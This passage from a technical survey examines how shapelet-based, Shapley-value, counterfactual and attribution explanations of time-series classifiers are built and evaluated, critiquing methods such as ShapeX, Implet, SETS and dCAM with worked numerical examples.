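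The film-review method passes because the words it selects are real evidence about the reviews. "Brilliant" suggests a positive review even if the model ignored the word. Similarly, a program could take a classifier's label and highlight a segment typical of that class. The evaluator would identify the class correctly, but the segment might have played no part in the classifier's decision. EVAL-X is therefore better at detecting arbitrary codes than at showing what a model relied on.

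### Keeping the other segments at a lower weight

SoftShape merges the low-scoring parts of a series instead of hiding them. It cuts a single-variable series into overlapping segments of equal length, converts each into a vector, and multiplies that vector by the segment's score, which is between 0 and 1. By default, it keeps the highest-scoring half of the vectors separate and adds the others into a single vector. The later layers receive this merged vector along with the separate ones.

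Liu and colleagues illustrate this with nine segments. Four are highlighted and remain separate, with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The other five are merged. Their scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 add up to 1.0, so together they have more weight than any one highlighted segment. If their vectors point in similar directions, the merged vector could have a considerable effect on the label.

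When Liu and colleagues trained SoftShape without the merged vector, its average accuracy on the UCR datasets fell from 93.3% to 91.2%. The drop was larger in reruns by Lee and colleagues, from 84.0% for the full model to 78.2% for a version restricted to the top segments, with about the same coverage as INSHAPE. Both comparisons measure accuracy over whole datasets, so they do not show how often the merged vector changes a label.

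Lee and colleagues object that SoftShape's merged segments make it unclear which patterns are responsible for a prediction. A figure showing only the top half of the segments omits the merged ones, but these form a single vector that anyone can remove from a trained SoftShape to see whether the label changes. In INSHAPE, the hidden segments influence the label through the selector's choices. Removing them from the predictor's input cannot reveal this effect because they are already absent from it.

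## Can shapelets explain a classifier that does not use them?

INSHAPE and SoftShape build the choice of segments into the classifier. A factory that already runs an accurate convolutional network would have to replace it to get such explanations. Post hoc methods leave the network as it is. They typically choose segments of a recording, alter them and measure how the network's output changes, so they can be applied to a network that contains nothing like a shapelet. The resulting explanation depends heavily on how the method chooses the segments.

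### Finding segments to test

ShapeX, by Huang and colleagues, uses a second network for this. The second network slides a few shapelets along each training series like convolutional kernels. At every time step, softmax turns their sums of products into activations that add up to 1. Training adjusts the shapelets to reduce three losses:

- **Classification loss:** a simple layer has to predict the true label from the activations.
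- **Matching loss:** each shapelet should lie close to the segment where its activation is highest.
- **Diversity loss:** the shapelets should differ from one another. (The printed formula penalises pairs with low similarity, which would make the shapelets more alike, so it presumably contains a slip.)

To explain a new series, ShapeX marks the steps where a shapelet's activation exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and three shapelets have sums of 2, 1 and 0 at one step, their activations are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the step joins the first shapelet's segment. Sums of −5, −6 and −7 would give the same activations, because softmax depends only on the differences between the sums. A marked segment therefore matches one shapelet better than the others, but may not match it well.

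ShapeX removes a segment by replacing it with a straight line between its end values. For example, (1, 4, 6, 2, 3) becomes (1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3). This avoids the sudden jumps that filling the segment with zeros would create.

### Dividing the effect between segments

Removing one segment at a time can be misleading if another segment carries the same information. ShapeX therefore uses Shapley values, which average a segment's effect over different combinations of the other segments. Suppose it marks two strides in a recording of someone running, and the classifier gives "running" these probabilities:

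| Strides kept | Probability of "running" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 |
| Only the first | 0.8 |
| Only the second | 0.6 |
| Neither | 0.2 |

A stride's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when the strides are put back one at a time, in each possible order, starting from neither. The first stride adds 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 if it is put back before the second and 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 if it is put back after, so its Shapley value is 0.45. The second stride adds 0.4 or 0.1, so its value is 0.25. The two values sum to 0.7, the whole difference between keeping both strides and keeping neither. Removing each stride alone from the full recording would have shown falls of only 0.3 and 0.1.

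With more segments, the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

value of segment n = average of [output with n and the segments before it − output with only the segments before it]

The averages don't show how the segments work together. Each stride would have a value of 0.35 if either one alone were enough for a probability of 0.9, and also if both were needed and the classifier otherwise gave 0.2. A reader can tell these cases apart only from the four probabilities.

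Ten segments can be combined in 1,024 ways, so ShapeX considers only combinations of segments that are connected in time, directly or through others. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this approximates the full calculation. The approximation can be poor for repeated movements. By their formulas, two distant strides that could each stand in for the other would each get a score of 0.7, because ShapeX would test each one only with the other removed.

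The last stage turns the values into a map by dividing each segment's absolute value evenly among its time steps. If the first stride above lasts 40 time steps and the second lasts 10, they get 0.011 and 0.025 per time step. The second stride then looks more than twice as important, although its total effect is smaller. Taking absolute values also makes evidence against the predicted class look the same as evidence for it.

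Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, found that dividing by segment length usually improved the scores of Shapley-based explanations, especially when segments were very uneven. They also compared eight ways of segmenting a series on five datasets with four classifiers. The number of segments mattered more than the method, and equal-length segments matched or beat most of the alternatives. But ShapeX did much worse on two datasets when Huang and colleagues replaced its segments with equal-length ones. Both results may be right, since the alternatives Papadeas and colleagues tested look for changes in the signal and do not learn from class labels.

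### Do the maps depend on the classifier?

Huang and colleagues compared ShapeX's maps with reference regions. Their ECG dataset contains 360-step heart recordings with and without atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Its reference regions are the QRS complexes, the sharp deflections in each heartbeat. They also generated four datasets of 800-step series in which the class depends on either how often a planted pattern occurs or which pattern it is.

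Their main measure is AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted steps that lie in the reference region, and recall is the share of the region that the map highlights. AUPRC combines them over all possible cutoffs, and a perfect map scores 1. In this table, the classifier is always a transformer:

| Map | ECG | Pattern count, normal height | Pattern count, extra height |
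|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeX | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.811 |
| Best earlier method | 0.660 | 0.476 | 0.639 |
| ShapeX with ShapeFormer's shapelets | 0.472 | 0.183 | 0.252 |
| ShapeX's activations alone | 0.698 | 0.610 | 0.703 |

The best earlier method on the ECG data was TimeX++, which assigns a score to each time step. On the two datasets where the type of pattern determines the class, ShapeX reached 0.610 and 0.679, compared with 0.248 and 0.390 for the best earlier methods. ShapeX clearly finds the reference regions better than the earlier methods do.

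Huang and colleagues conclude from the third row that a method has to learn its shapelets for the purpose of explanation. But none of ShapeX's three losses involves the classifier it explains. ShapeX's shapelets come from the recordings and their true labels, as ShapeFormer's do. The drop therefore shows that the two methods find different patterns in the data, but not which patterns the transformer uses.

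In the last row, the map consists of the second network's activations, without any Shapley values. The calculation doesn't involve the transformer, yet the map has an AUPRC of 0.698 on the ECG data. Testing the transformer raises this by only 0.025, although it helps more on one of the synthetic datasets and makes the map cover the QRS complexes much more completely. Most of ShapeX's AUPRC on the ECG data therefore requires no information about the transformer.

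ShapeX's ECG score also hardly changed when Huang and colleagues explained other classifiers. It was 0.723 for the transformer, 0.720 for a convolutional network and 0.721 for a recurrent network. The scores of Integrated Gradients, which uses the classifier's gradients, ranged from 0.418 to 0.504. Huang and colleagues attribute the stability to ShapeX's ability to preserve true causal relationships. The three networks may rely on the same parts of the heartbeat, but a method that mostly describes the data would be just as stable. One could test this by explaining a network known to rely on a planted spike, like the one Ibarra and colleagues trained, and checking whether the map moves to the spike.

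The best evidence that ShapeX's maps reflect the classifier comes from a test on 112 UCR datasets. Huang and colleagues altered the lowest-scoring time steps first and measured how well the classifier still separated the classes. On average, it separated them better with ShapeX's ranking than with the other rankings. The test uses the classifier's output, but a good map of how the classes differ could also score well, because an accurate classifier usually relies on some of those differences.

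### What the causal claim covers

According to Huang and colleagues, ShapeX reveals causal relationships, not just correlations. They support this with a proof that its Shapley values equal a "model-level" conditional average treatment effect. A conditional average treatment effect is the expected change in an outcome due to a treatment, given the context. Here the outcome is the classifier's output, the treatment is keeping a segment instead of replacing it with a straight line, and the context is the other segments that remain.

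With these definitions, the treatment effect and the Shapley value are the same average, so the proof only substitutes one for the other. Huang and colleagues credit the causal interpretation to the shapelets, but the same proof would work for segments chosen at random. They also assume that one segment's effect does not depend on whether the others are altered. The proof does not need this assumption, which is false in the running example, where the first stride adds 0.6 without the second and 0.3 with it.

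The claim is correct in this narrow sense. When someone changes a trained classifier's input, the resulting change in output is an effect of that intervention. But the size of the effect depends on what replaces the segment. *GRAIL* (2026), a paper on a different replacement method, makes this point about Shapley values in general. The effect also concerns only the classifier. In a case study of finger-bone outlines, however, Huang and colleagues call the highlighted region "the true biomechanical determinant of class labels". Altering a network's input cannot establish that claim about bones.

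A classifier may also rely on something that ShapeX never tests. For example, classifier A from the first section recognises badminton by the average of a rotation trace, which the faulty watch raises by 0.3. If ShapeX marks a 20-step segment of this trace, both ends of the segment lie near 0.3. The straight line that replaces the segment therefore also lies near 0.3, and the average barely changes. Every segment would get a Shapley value near zero, even though the label depends entirely on this trace.

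A spike outside the marked segments would also go unnoticed. The second network only has to learn enough patterns to predict the true labels. If it learns the real movement while the classifier uses the spike, the spike never becomes a candidate.

A simple check for both problems is to compare the output with all the segments kept and the output with all of them replaced. Shapley values add up to the difference between the two. If the probability of "badminton" falls only from 0.95 to 0.94, the segments account for almost none of it. This check works if the rest of the recording stays unchanged. A figure could print both numbers, since the colours alone can mislead. In CoLaX, a successor to ShapeX, Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026) divide every map by its largest value, so effects of 0.002 and 0.001 would appear as 1 and 0.5.

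CoLaX addresses a different weakness, which is that the same pattern can mean different things in different recordings. A fast heartbeat may be normal during exercise but not at rest. CoLaX summarises the whole series and uses the summary to strengthen or weaken each shapelet's activations before marking segments. Its average AUPRC on the four synthetic datasets was 0.888, compared with 0.685 for ShapeX. When Zhang and colleagues gave each shapelet the same weight in every series, the average fell to 0.637, so adjusting the weights to each recording evidently helps. On the ECG data, CoLaX's AUPRC was only slightly higher than ShapeX's (0.741 against 0.723), and ShapeX did better on two other measures.

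Zhang and colleagues also found that ShapeX's second network can learn a shortcut of its own. On another heartbeat dataset, its activations clustered at the ends of the recordings, and it labelled an abnormal beat normal. They point out that this does not measure how faithful the final explanation is, but segments chosen this way could easily miss what the classifier uses. They call CoLaX's explanations correlational rather than strictly causal, although CoLaX calculates Shapley values much as ShapeX does.

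### Several variables

The published version of ShapeX handles only one variable. Zhang and colleagues extended ShapeX and CoLaX to a synthetic dataset with two variables, in which the class depends on the combination of patterns. Each candidate segment belonged to one variable. AUPRC was 0.535 for CoLaX and 0.488 for ShapeX, well below their scores on most of the single-variable datasets.

The number of combinations also doubles with each added segment. Two segments in each of the six BasicMotions variables make 12 segments and 4,096 combinations. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) reduces this number by grouping variables that vary together and dividing each group into its own time segments. If the three acceleration variables formed one group and the three rotation variables another, two segments per group would give only 16 combinations. The result could show that acceleration mattered during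 the swing, but not which of its three axes did.

### Choosing segments with the classifier's help

Meng, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Implet*, avoid training separate shapelets because these might reflect the data instead of the model. They use an existing attribution method, such as one based on gradients, to score how much each time step contributes to the trained classifier's output, then extract runs of high-scoring steps.

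Suppose the rescaled scores of four consecutive steps are 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 and −0.6. Implet adds a bonus of 0.1 per step to discourage very short segments. The first three steps total 3.9 and all four total 3.4, so the segment ends after the third. It qualifies because its total exceeds the threshold of 1 and it has at least three steps. (The printed formula uses absolute scores, which would make every segment grow to the maximum of half the series. Meng and colleagues cannot have used it in this form, because they report typical lengths of three steps for series of 24.)

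To test Implet's segments, Meng and colleagues replaced each with a smooth random curve that joins the series at both ends. Across 13 two-class UCR datasets and two networks, this almost always reduced accuracy more than replacing random segments of equal length.

They ran the same test on patterns from a standard shapelet transform. Replacing these patterns often reduced accuracy considerably, but replacing random segments of the same length usually reduced it about as much, and sometimes more. This is direct evidence that a pattern can separate the classes in the data without being especially important to a given network.

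Implet's segments had less effect on InceptionTime than on the simpler fully convolutional network. Meng and colleagues suggest that InceptionTime can classify a series from the parts outside those segments. Implet also performed poorly on the Earthquakes dataset, where several events matter, and on FordA, where the class depends on frequencies that recur throughout the series. Replacing all of Implet's segments at once improved the results on Earthquakes, but the results on FordA remained poor for the simpler network.

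Implet can also group similar segments into patterns shared by many recordings. On GunPoint, the groups for each class show a rising and a falling movement of the hand. To test such patterns, Meng and colleagues searched for similar shapes in recordings not used to form the groups. Replacing these shapes reduced accuracy almost as much as replacing segments chosen from the attribution scores, so the patterns carry over to new recordings.

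Implet's explanations depend on the original attribution scores. If the attribution method gives a high score to a stretch of the series that the network does not use, Implet still extracts that stretch as a neat segment. Its results varied with the attribution method, and LIME and SHAP worked less well because their scores tend to be scattered.

*InteDisUX* goes further by using the classifier's output to decide where segments begin and end (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It divides the series into short equal pieces and merges neighbours step by step. A merge must not reduce the "faithfulness" score, which is how far the probability of the true label falls when the most important segment is reversed in time. InteDisUX scored higher than three earlier methods on all 12 datasets tested, but this is partly because it uses the same score to choose its segments. Reversal is also a weak test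 for some shapes, because a symmetrical peak such as (0, 2, 0) stays the same and the test would show no effect however much the classifier relied on it.

### Swapping segments until the label changes

A counterfactual explanation shows a change to the recording that would have produced a different label. Bahri, Filali Boubrahimi and Hamdi (2022), in *Shapelet-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Multivariate Time Series*, build such changes from shapelets. Their method, SETS, first finds shapelets that occur in only one class. To turn a walking recording into badminton, it would then:

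1. find the most similar badminton recording;
2. replace the walking shapelets in one variable with that recording's values at the same time steps;
3. insert badminton shapelets where they usually occur;
4. move on to other variables, and then to combinations of variables, if the label has still not changed.

SETS checks the classifier's label as it alters the recording and stops as soon as the label changes to badminton. The result is easy to verify by feeding the altered recording to the classifier. Unlike a highlighted segment, it also shows a specific alternative shape that leads to a different label.

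Bahri and colleagues tested SETS on 12-hour recordings of the sun's magnetic field, from which a simple neural network predicted the strength of the next solar flare. They generated three altered recordings for each test recording, 1,221 in all. SETS changed an average of 2.62 variables, and its total absolute change averaged 91, compared with 2,132 for CoMTE, an earlier method that replaces entire variables with those of another recording. The 2026 paper *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* also reports, from a comparison on synthetic data, that CoMTE changes large parts of the input.

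Small changes may still produce unrealistic recordings, so Bahri and colleagues used four outlier detectors to compare the altered recordings with real ones. Two flagged none of the recordings from SETS, and the other two flagged about 6%, if the printed values are fractions. For CoMTE, two detectors flagged almost none and the other two flagged about 82%. SETS did well on all four, but the CoMTE results show how much the assessment depends on the detector.

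None of the detectors checks whether the variables fit together physically. If SETS inserted a racket swing into the x-axis acceleration of a walking recording and left the other five variables unchanged, each trace might look normal, but no arm could have produced all six at once. The classifier might not respond to such a recording as it would to a real swing.

Even a realistic counterfactual may not show why the classifier chose the original label. If inserting a swing changes the label from "walking" to "badminton", the classifier responds to swings in that recording, but it may have chosen "walking" because of the strides, and altering those might have changed the label too. SETS tries shapelets in order of information gain, which is calculated from the training labels, and displays the first successful change. A change that the classifier is more sensitive to could come later in the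 order or involve no shapelet at all. *TriShGAN* (2025), a later method for multivariate series, also selects its shapelets by information gain. SETS also rescales the values it inserts to the original range, so the faulty watch's constant offset could remain after every swap.

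## Does a match with known or expert-marked segments prove an explanation right?

Different explanation methods can highlight different parts of the same recording. One way to choose between them is to compare each with a ground-truth mask, which marks the variables and time steps that carry the class signal. Researchers get these masks by adding a known signal to artificial data or by asking experts to mark real recordings.

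### Scoring a map against a mask

Suppose a recording has two variables and three intervals, and the class signal is in the acceleration variable during intervals 2 and 3. An explanation scores all six cells, and a program compares its ranking with the mask:

| Rank | Cell | Score | In the mask? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rotation, interval 2 | 0.9 | No | 0 | 0 |
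| 2 | Acceleration, interval 2 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Rotation, interval 3 | 0.6 | No | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Acceleration, interval 3 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5 | Acceleration, interval 1 | 0.1 | No | 0.40 | 1 |
| 6 | Rotation, interval 1 | 0 | No | 0.33 | 1 |

A common way to calculate AUPRC is to average the precision at the ranks where recall rises. Here that gives (0.50 + 0.50)/2 = 0.50. If the mask recorded only time, the program would add up the scores in each interval (0.1, 1.7 and 1.1), and the same map would get a perfect 1. With many cells, a random ranking gets an AUPRC of about the fraction of cells in the mask, so 0.3 is good if the mask covers 2% of the cells and poor if it covers 40%.

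In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) found that post hoc methods usually identified the right time steps but highlighted almost every variable within them. Many of the maps were about as good as random ones. The researchers tested the methods on networks that were more than 95% accurate, using 70 generated datasets with 50 variables and 50 time steps. In most of the datasets, the signal was a constant added to certain cells in one class and subtracted in the other.

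To fix this, Ismail and colleagues score time steps and variables separately. Their method hides one time step at a time across all variables and measures how much the map changes. For the steps with the largest changes, it then hides one variable at a time and multiplies the two scores. On two of the datasets, this raised the AUPRC of a plain gradient map from 0.331 to 0.399 and from 0.225 to 0.335.

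*dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) also changes the network. Convolutional networks usually merge all variables in the first layer, so a standard class activation map has only one value per time step. For a badminton smash recorded by six motion sensors, it highlights the same moment in all six. dCAM feeds the variables to the network in many different orders. A variable gets a high score at a time step if the activation at that step changes with the variable's place in the order and is also high on average.

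Boniol and colleagues planted two patterns in ten-variable series. In the first dataset below, only one class contains the patterns. In the second, both classes contain them, but the patterns occur at the same time in only one class. A random map has an AUPRC of 0.02 on both datasets.

| Network and map | Presence of patterns: accuracy | AUPRC | Timing of patterns: accuracy | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
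| Merges variables, standard map | 95% | 0.07 | 71% | 0.03 |
| Keeps variables separate | 100% | 0.92 | 53% | 0.03 |
| dCAM | 100% | 0.38 | 100% | 0.43 |

A network that keeps the variables separate gives by far the best map when each pattern is informative by itself. When the class depends on timing across variables, that network can barely classify the series, so its map has no learned signal to show. dCAM has the same problem with 100 variables, where accuracy on the timing dataset falls to 56% and AUPRC to 0.004. A low score is therefore evidence against an explanation method only if the network has learned the planted signal.

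### Planted patterns with competing signals

Planted signals make the most reliable masks because the researchers know exactly where the classes differ. In a recent example, *AnchorMoE* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a multivariate classifier with a built-in explanation. The classifier divides a recording into patches that span all the variables and calculates how much each patch contributes to each class score, with the contributions adding up exactly to the score.

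Their four synthetic datasets have three classes, four variables and 128 time steps of random noise. Each recording contains one or two planted patterns of 16 steps, such as a square wave or a bump, in variables that depend on the class. The datasets also contain other signals that the mask leaves out. The scores are AUPRC, averaged over three training runs:

| Planted patterns | Signal outside the mask | Random map | Gradient | Best post hoc method | AnchorMoE |
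|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Weak offset that depends on the class | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Two | Weak offset that depends on the class | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Two | One strong distractor unrelated to the class | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Two | Three strong distractors unrelated to the class | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

AnchorMoE scored highest on all four datasets, although on the first, only 56% of its top-ranked patches were in the mask. The masks mark times but not variables, so the benchmark cannot detect the confusion between the two that Ismail and colleagues found.

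Like the faulty watch, the offset in the first two datasets carries information about the class, but the mask treats it as background. If a classifier used the offset, an explanation that correctly highlighted it would lose points. Gradient maps scored below random on exactly these two datasets. They may have been wrong, or the classifier may have used the offset, and AUPRC cannot distinguish these possibilities. Xie and colleagues also do not specify which classifier the post hoc methods explained. If it was not AnchorMoE, the table compares classifiers as well as explanations.

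AnchorMoE reduces the contribution of patches that it estimates to be unreliable. When Xie and colleagues removed this step, AUPRC fell sharply, while accuracy on real datasets fell only moderately. Both versions classify by adding up patch contributions, so each map correctly shows the contributions its version used. The version without the step probably scored worse because it relied more on the background. Xie and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation of a poor model will accurately show the model's reliance on noise. Comparing a map with a mask therefore tests the classifier and the explanation together.

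### What a classifier could use and what it does use

High scores can be misleading too. Suppose every recording has one variable and 128 steps of noise with a standard deviation of 0.18, as in Xie and colleagues' data. In class A, a block of 16 steps is raised by 1. A classifier averages all 128 steps and outputs "A" if the mean exceeds 0.0625. The mean is about 0.125 in class A and 0 in class B, and noise changes it by only about 0.016, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

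Each step contributes its value divided by 128 to the mean. A map of these contributions highlights the block and matches the mask almost perfectly, even though the classifier would give the same answer if the 16 raised values were scattered over the recording. A reader would naturally but wrongly conclude from the match that the classifier recognises the block. A gradient map would be flat, because a small change to any step has the same effect on the mean. It would match the mask no better than a random map, even though it correctly shows how the classifier responds to small changes.

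A classifier may also use only part of the planted signal. In Boniol and colleagues' first dataset, either of the two patterns is enough to identify the class. If a network uses only one, a correct map will miss half the mask. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that only part of each pattern may distinguish the classes.

Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by leaving the classifier fewer alternatives. In some of Ismail and colleagues' datasets, the signal occupies less than 10% of the cells, compared with more than 35% in others, so fewer cells carry the same information. Researchers can also alter the planted signal and check the classifier's output. Scattering the raised values in the example above would show that the classifier was averaging them.

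Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, used a different task to test explanation methods. A standard electrocardiogram (ECG) has 12 variables, called leads, which record the heart's electrical activity from different angles. They trained networks to output the height of a particular wave in each lead. The correct answer is by definition a property of that wave in that lead, so the map for each output should highlight it. They measured this with

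specificity of a lead = size of the attribution in that lead / sum of the sizes over all 12 leads

A map spread evenly over the 12 leads scores 1/12, or about 0.08, and a map confined to the correct lead scores 1. Wagner and colleagues also checked whether the map highlighted the correct part of the heartbeat. Of the four methods they tested, only plain gradient maps were well focused in time. Grad-CAM, which they describe as the most popular method for ECGs, was not.

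A network could still solve this task in other ways. Lead III always equals lead II minus lead I, so a network could work out a wave's height in lead III from the other two leads. An explanation method that works well on this task may do worse on a network trained to diagnose disease.

### When experts provide the mask

With real recordings, researchers usually have to rely on expert knowledge to identify the segments that matter. In heartbeats, these are often the sharp QRS complexes. In outlines of finger bones, they might be the growth plate, the zone near the end of a young bone where it lengthens. A map that highlights these segments is plausible, but it may show only where the classes differ, not what the classifier uses.

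An expert-marked region may also leave out signs that identify the class. Huang and colleagues use QRS complexes as the mask because they consider them critical for classifying arrhythmias (abnormal heart rhythms). But doctors recognise some arrhythmias mainly by other signs. In atrial fibrillation, for example, the intervals between the complexes are irregular, and the small P wave that normally precedes each complex is absent. A classifier that responded to missing P waves would be medically sensible, but a faithful map of it would highlight stretches outside the mask.

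Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues (2026), in *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*, compared maps with marks on individual recordings. Two experts marked 20 ECGs without seeing the original diagnosis or the network's prediction. The network distinguishes normal from abnormal ECGs with 83% accuracy. Agreement was measured by the Dice score:

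Dice = 2 × overlap / (area the experts marked + area the map highlights)

The best maps scored 0.47 on the 12 leads. When the researchers combined the leads and projected the result onto a three-dimensional reconstruction of the heart's electrical activity, the score was 0.56.

These scores are hard to judge without knowing how much of each recording the experts marked. If they marked 30%, a map that highlighted everything would score 0.46, and if they marked 40%, it would score 0.57. Dobiczek and colleagues also chose the attribution method, the processing and the cutoff that gave the best agreement on these same 20 cases. They scored only the leads that the experts had marked, so highlighting the wrong leads did not lower a map's score.

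The maps matched the experts' marks at least as well when the network's diagnosis differed from the experts'. With the three-dimensional version, the Dice score was 0.57 when the diagnoses differed and 0.50 when they agreed. With the 12 leads, the scores were 0.48 and 0.47. Dobiczek and colleagues suggest that the attribution finds the abnormal pattern even when the network's final layer gets the label wrong. The map may instead mostly follow the shape of the heartbeat and would then look much the same whatever the network's output. Twenty cases are too few to settle this, but they show that a map can match expert marks even when the network's diagnosis differs from the expert's.

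Disagreement with experts is just as ambiguous. In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) recommend examining recordings where the map and the labelled segment barely overlap, because the network may have learned a shortcut or the label may be wrong. They add that this check works only if the explanation method is faithful. For classifier A and the faulty watch, a correct map would have no overlap with the badminton coach's labels. The network may also have found a real signal that experts don't know. Wagner and colleagues cite networks that detect anaemia from an ECG, which human experts find hard or impossible.

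### Randomising the weights

One quick check is to replace a network's trained weights with random ones and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot explain what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran this check on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), randomizing the layers from last to first. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not. Adebayo and colleagues compare such methods to an edge detector, which produces convincing outlines of objects without any trained model.

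A tall peak in a time series can have the same effect as an edge in an image. Suppose three steps have the values 0.1, 3 and 0.1, and an explanation multiplies each value by its weight:

| Weights | Contributions |
|---|---|
| Trained: 0.2, 1, 0.1 | 0.02, 3, 0.01 |
| Random: 0.7, −0.4, −0.9 | 0.07, −1.2, −0.09 |

If the map ignores signs, it highlights the second step both times, only because that value is large. Adebayo and colleagues saw something similar with Integrated Gradients. The outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised many layers, although the signs had changed. A map could likewise highlight the QRS complex only because its values are large, and still pass an expert's inspection.

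Löffler and colleagues repeated the test with nine methods on time-series classifiers. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP gave clearly different maps after randomisation. Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (which traces the output back through the network) often gave similar ones. Guided Grad-CAM also gave very consistent maps for recordings of the same class, which a reader might mistake for reliability.

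*LightX3ECG* (2022) reports a smaller version of the test that changes only the final layer of an ECG classifier. Over 100 recordings, the average rank correlation between the old and new maps was at most 0.11 for the paper's own version of Grad-CAM and at most 0.18 for SHAP, where 1 would mean the same ranking. Both methods passed, but this is weak evidence. A method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass, because different weights would give different noise.

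For attention maps, the network's design determines the result of this smaller test. LAXCAT and ShapeFormer calculate their attention weights before the final layer, so randomising that layer would make the predicted labels useless but leave the attention map unchanged. ShapeFormer's overlay of shapelets would remain even if all the weights outside the shapelets were random.

A second test from Adebayo and colleagues compares the maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of one trained on shuffled labels. ShapeFormer's overlay would probably change in this test, because it uses shapelets that the program selects using the labels.

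### Training again with another seed

The other easy check is to retrain the network from a different random starting point, or seed, and compare the two networks' maps for the same recordings. If the maps differ, the networks may rely on different parts of the input. With two nearly identical accelerometers on one wrist, for example, one network might use the first and the other the second, and both maps would be right. The explanation method may also be unstable. LIME, for instance, tests random changes to the input, so running it twice on the same network shows how much of the difference comes from the method.

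A map that stays the same after retraining is more informative if it also changes when the weights are randomised. Otherwise, it may be stable only because it follows the tallest peaks in the recording. Individual maps also need to be compared between training runs, because an average over many recordings can stay the same even if the maps change. AnchorMoE's AUPRC varied little between its three runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.018, but its individual maps may still have differed.

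### Which recordings appear in the figure

Masks and randomisation tests usually cover many recordings, while a case study shows one or two. Those examples can be much more convincing than the method's average over the dataset, as LAXCAT's printed brain maps were. Even a useless method produces some good examples by chance. Suppose a program highlights one of nine intervals at random in each of the 40 BasicMotions test recordings, and a coach marks one interval in each. The two will agree in four or five recordings on average, and someone who looks through all 40 maps for a match has a 99% chance of finding at least one.

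Wagner and colleagues aligned the heartbeats and averaged the maps over many patients with the same diagnosis to avoid relying on single examples. But they averaged only the 100 recordings with the highest predicted scores for each diagnosis, so the result describes the network's most confident decisions. Xie and colleagues also limited their test, scoring only correctly classified recordings. This is reasonable for testing whether a map highlights a planted pattern, but it leaves out the errors that a user may most want to understand. Averaging can also hide differences between recordings, because an average map that highlights two segments may combine decisions that each depended on only one of them.

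*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* reports a study of 60 people recruited around a university. Twenty were given LIME explanations, 20 SHAP explanations and 20 no explanation. The researchers ruled out a test in a real application because of the time and cost. The participants' favourable answers therefore don't show whether specialists would find the explanations useful. Wagner and colleagues also leave it to future studies with cardiologists to determine whether single maps are useful.

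Authors can prevent much of the selection bias by choosing recordings by a rule set before they look at any maps, such as taking the first test recording of each class and the first one that the network misclassifies. If a mask is available, they can instead show the recordings with the best, median and worst scores. BasicMotions has only 40 test recordings, so an appendix could include all their maps.

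## What does deleting a highlighted segment show?

A match with a mask cannot establish what the classifier used. A deletion test addresses that question more directly and needs no mask. Researchers replace the highlighted parts of a recording with something uninformative and check whether the prediction changes. The usual procedure is:

1. Rank the segments, or single time steps, by the scores in the explanation.
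2. Replace the highest-ranked one, run the classifier again and record the probability of the class it originally predicted.
3. Replace the next one as well, and continue down the same ranking.
4. Start again from the original recording, once in random order and once with the lowest-ranked segments first.

An invented badminton recording might give these probabilities:

| Segments replaced | Highest-ranked first | Random order | Lowest-ranked first |
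|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Replacing the highest-ranked segments tests whether the prediction depends on them, and replacing the lowest-ranked segments tests whether the remaining ones are enough to preserve it. A map that highlights only half of the relevant segments can pass the first test and fail the second. Replacing segments in random order shows how much the replacements degrade the prediction regardless of the ranking.

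The degradation score compares the two extreme orders by averaging the gap between the last and second columns after each replacement, here (0.35 + 0.59 + 0.65)/3 = 0.53. A score of 0 means the ranking made no difference, and a negative score means the supposedly unimportant parts mattered more.

### A flat line can look like standing

Deleting a segment gives the classifier a different recording rather than one with a gap, so the result depends on what the new recording looks like.

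Suppose a classifier averages the size of the movement over five segments and outputs "walking" if the average exceeds 0.5, and "standing" otherwise. A walking recording has movements of 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.8. A standing recording has 0.1 in every segment. A researcher replaces two segments, either with a flat line or with strides of size 1.4 from another walking recording:

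| Replacement | Walking, top two segments | Walking, bottom two segments | Standing, any two segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 0.26, "standing" | 0.72, "walking" | 0.06, "standing" |
| Sampled strides | 0.82, "walking" | 1.28, "walking" | 0.62, "walking" |

If the researcher replaces the deleted segments with flat lines, the test works for the walking recording but cannot work for the standing one. The classifier labels a flat line as standing, so flattening segments of the standing recording doesn't change its label, and no ranking of those segments could score well. If the researcher uses sampled strides instead, the walking label survives both deletions, and the standing label changes whichever two segments the researcher picks. Only the replacement differs between the two versions of the test, since the classifier and the explanation stay the same.

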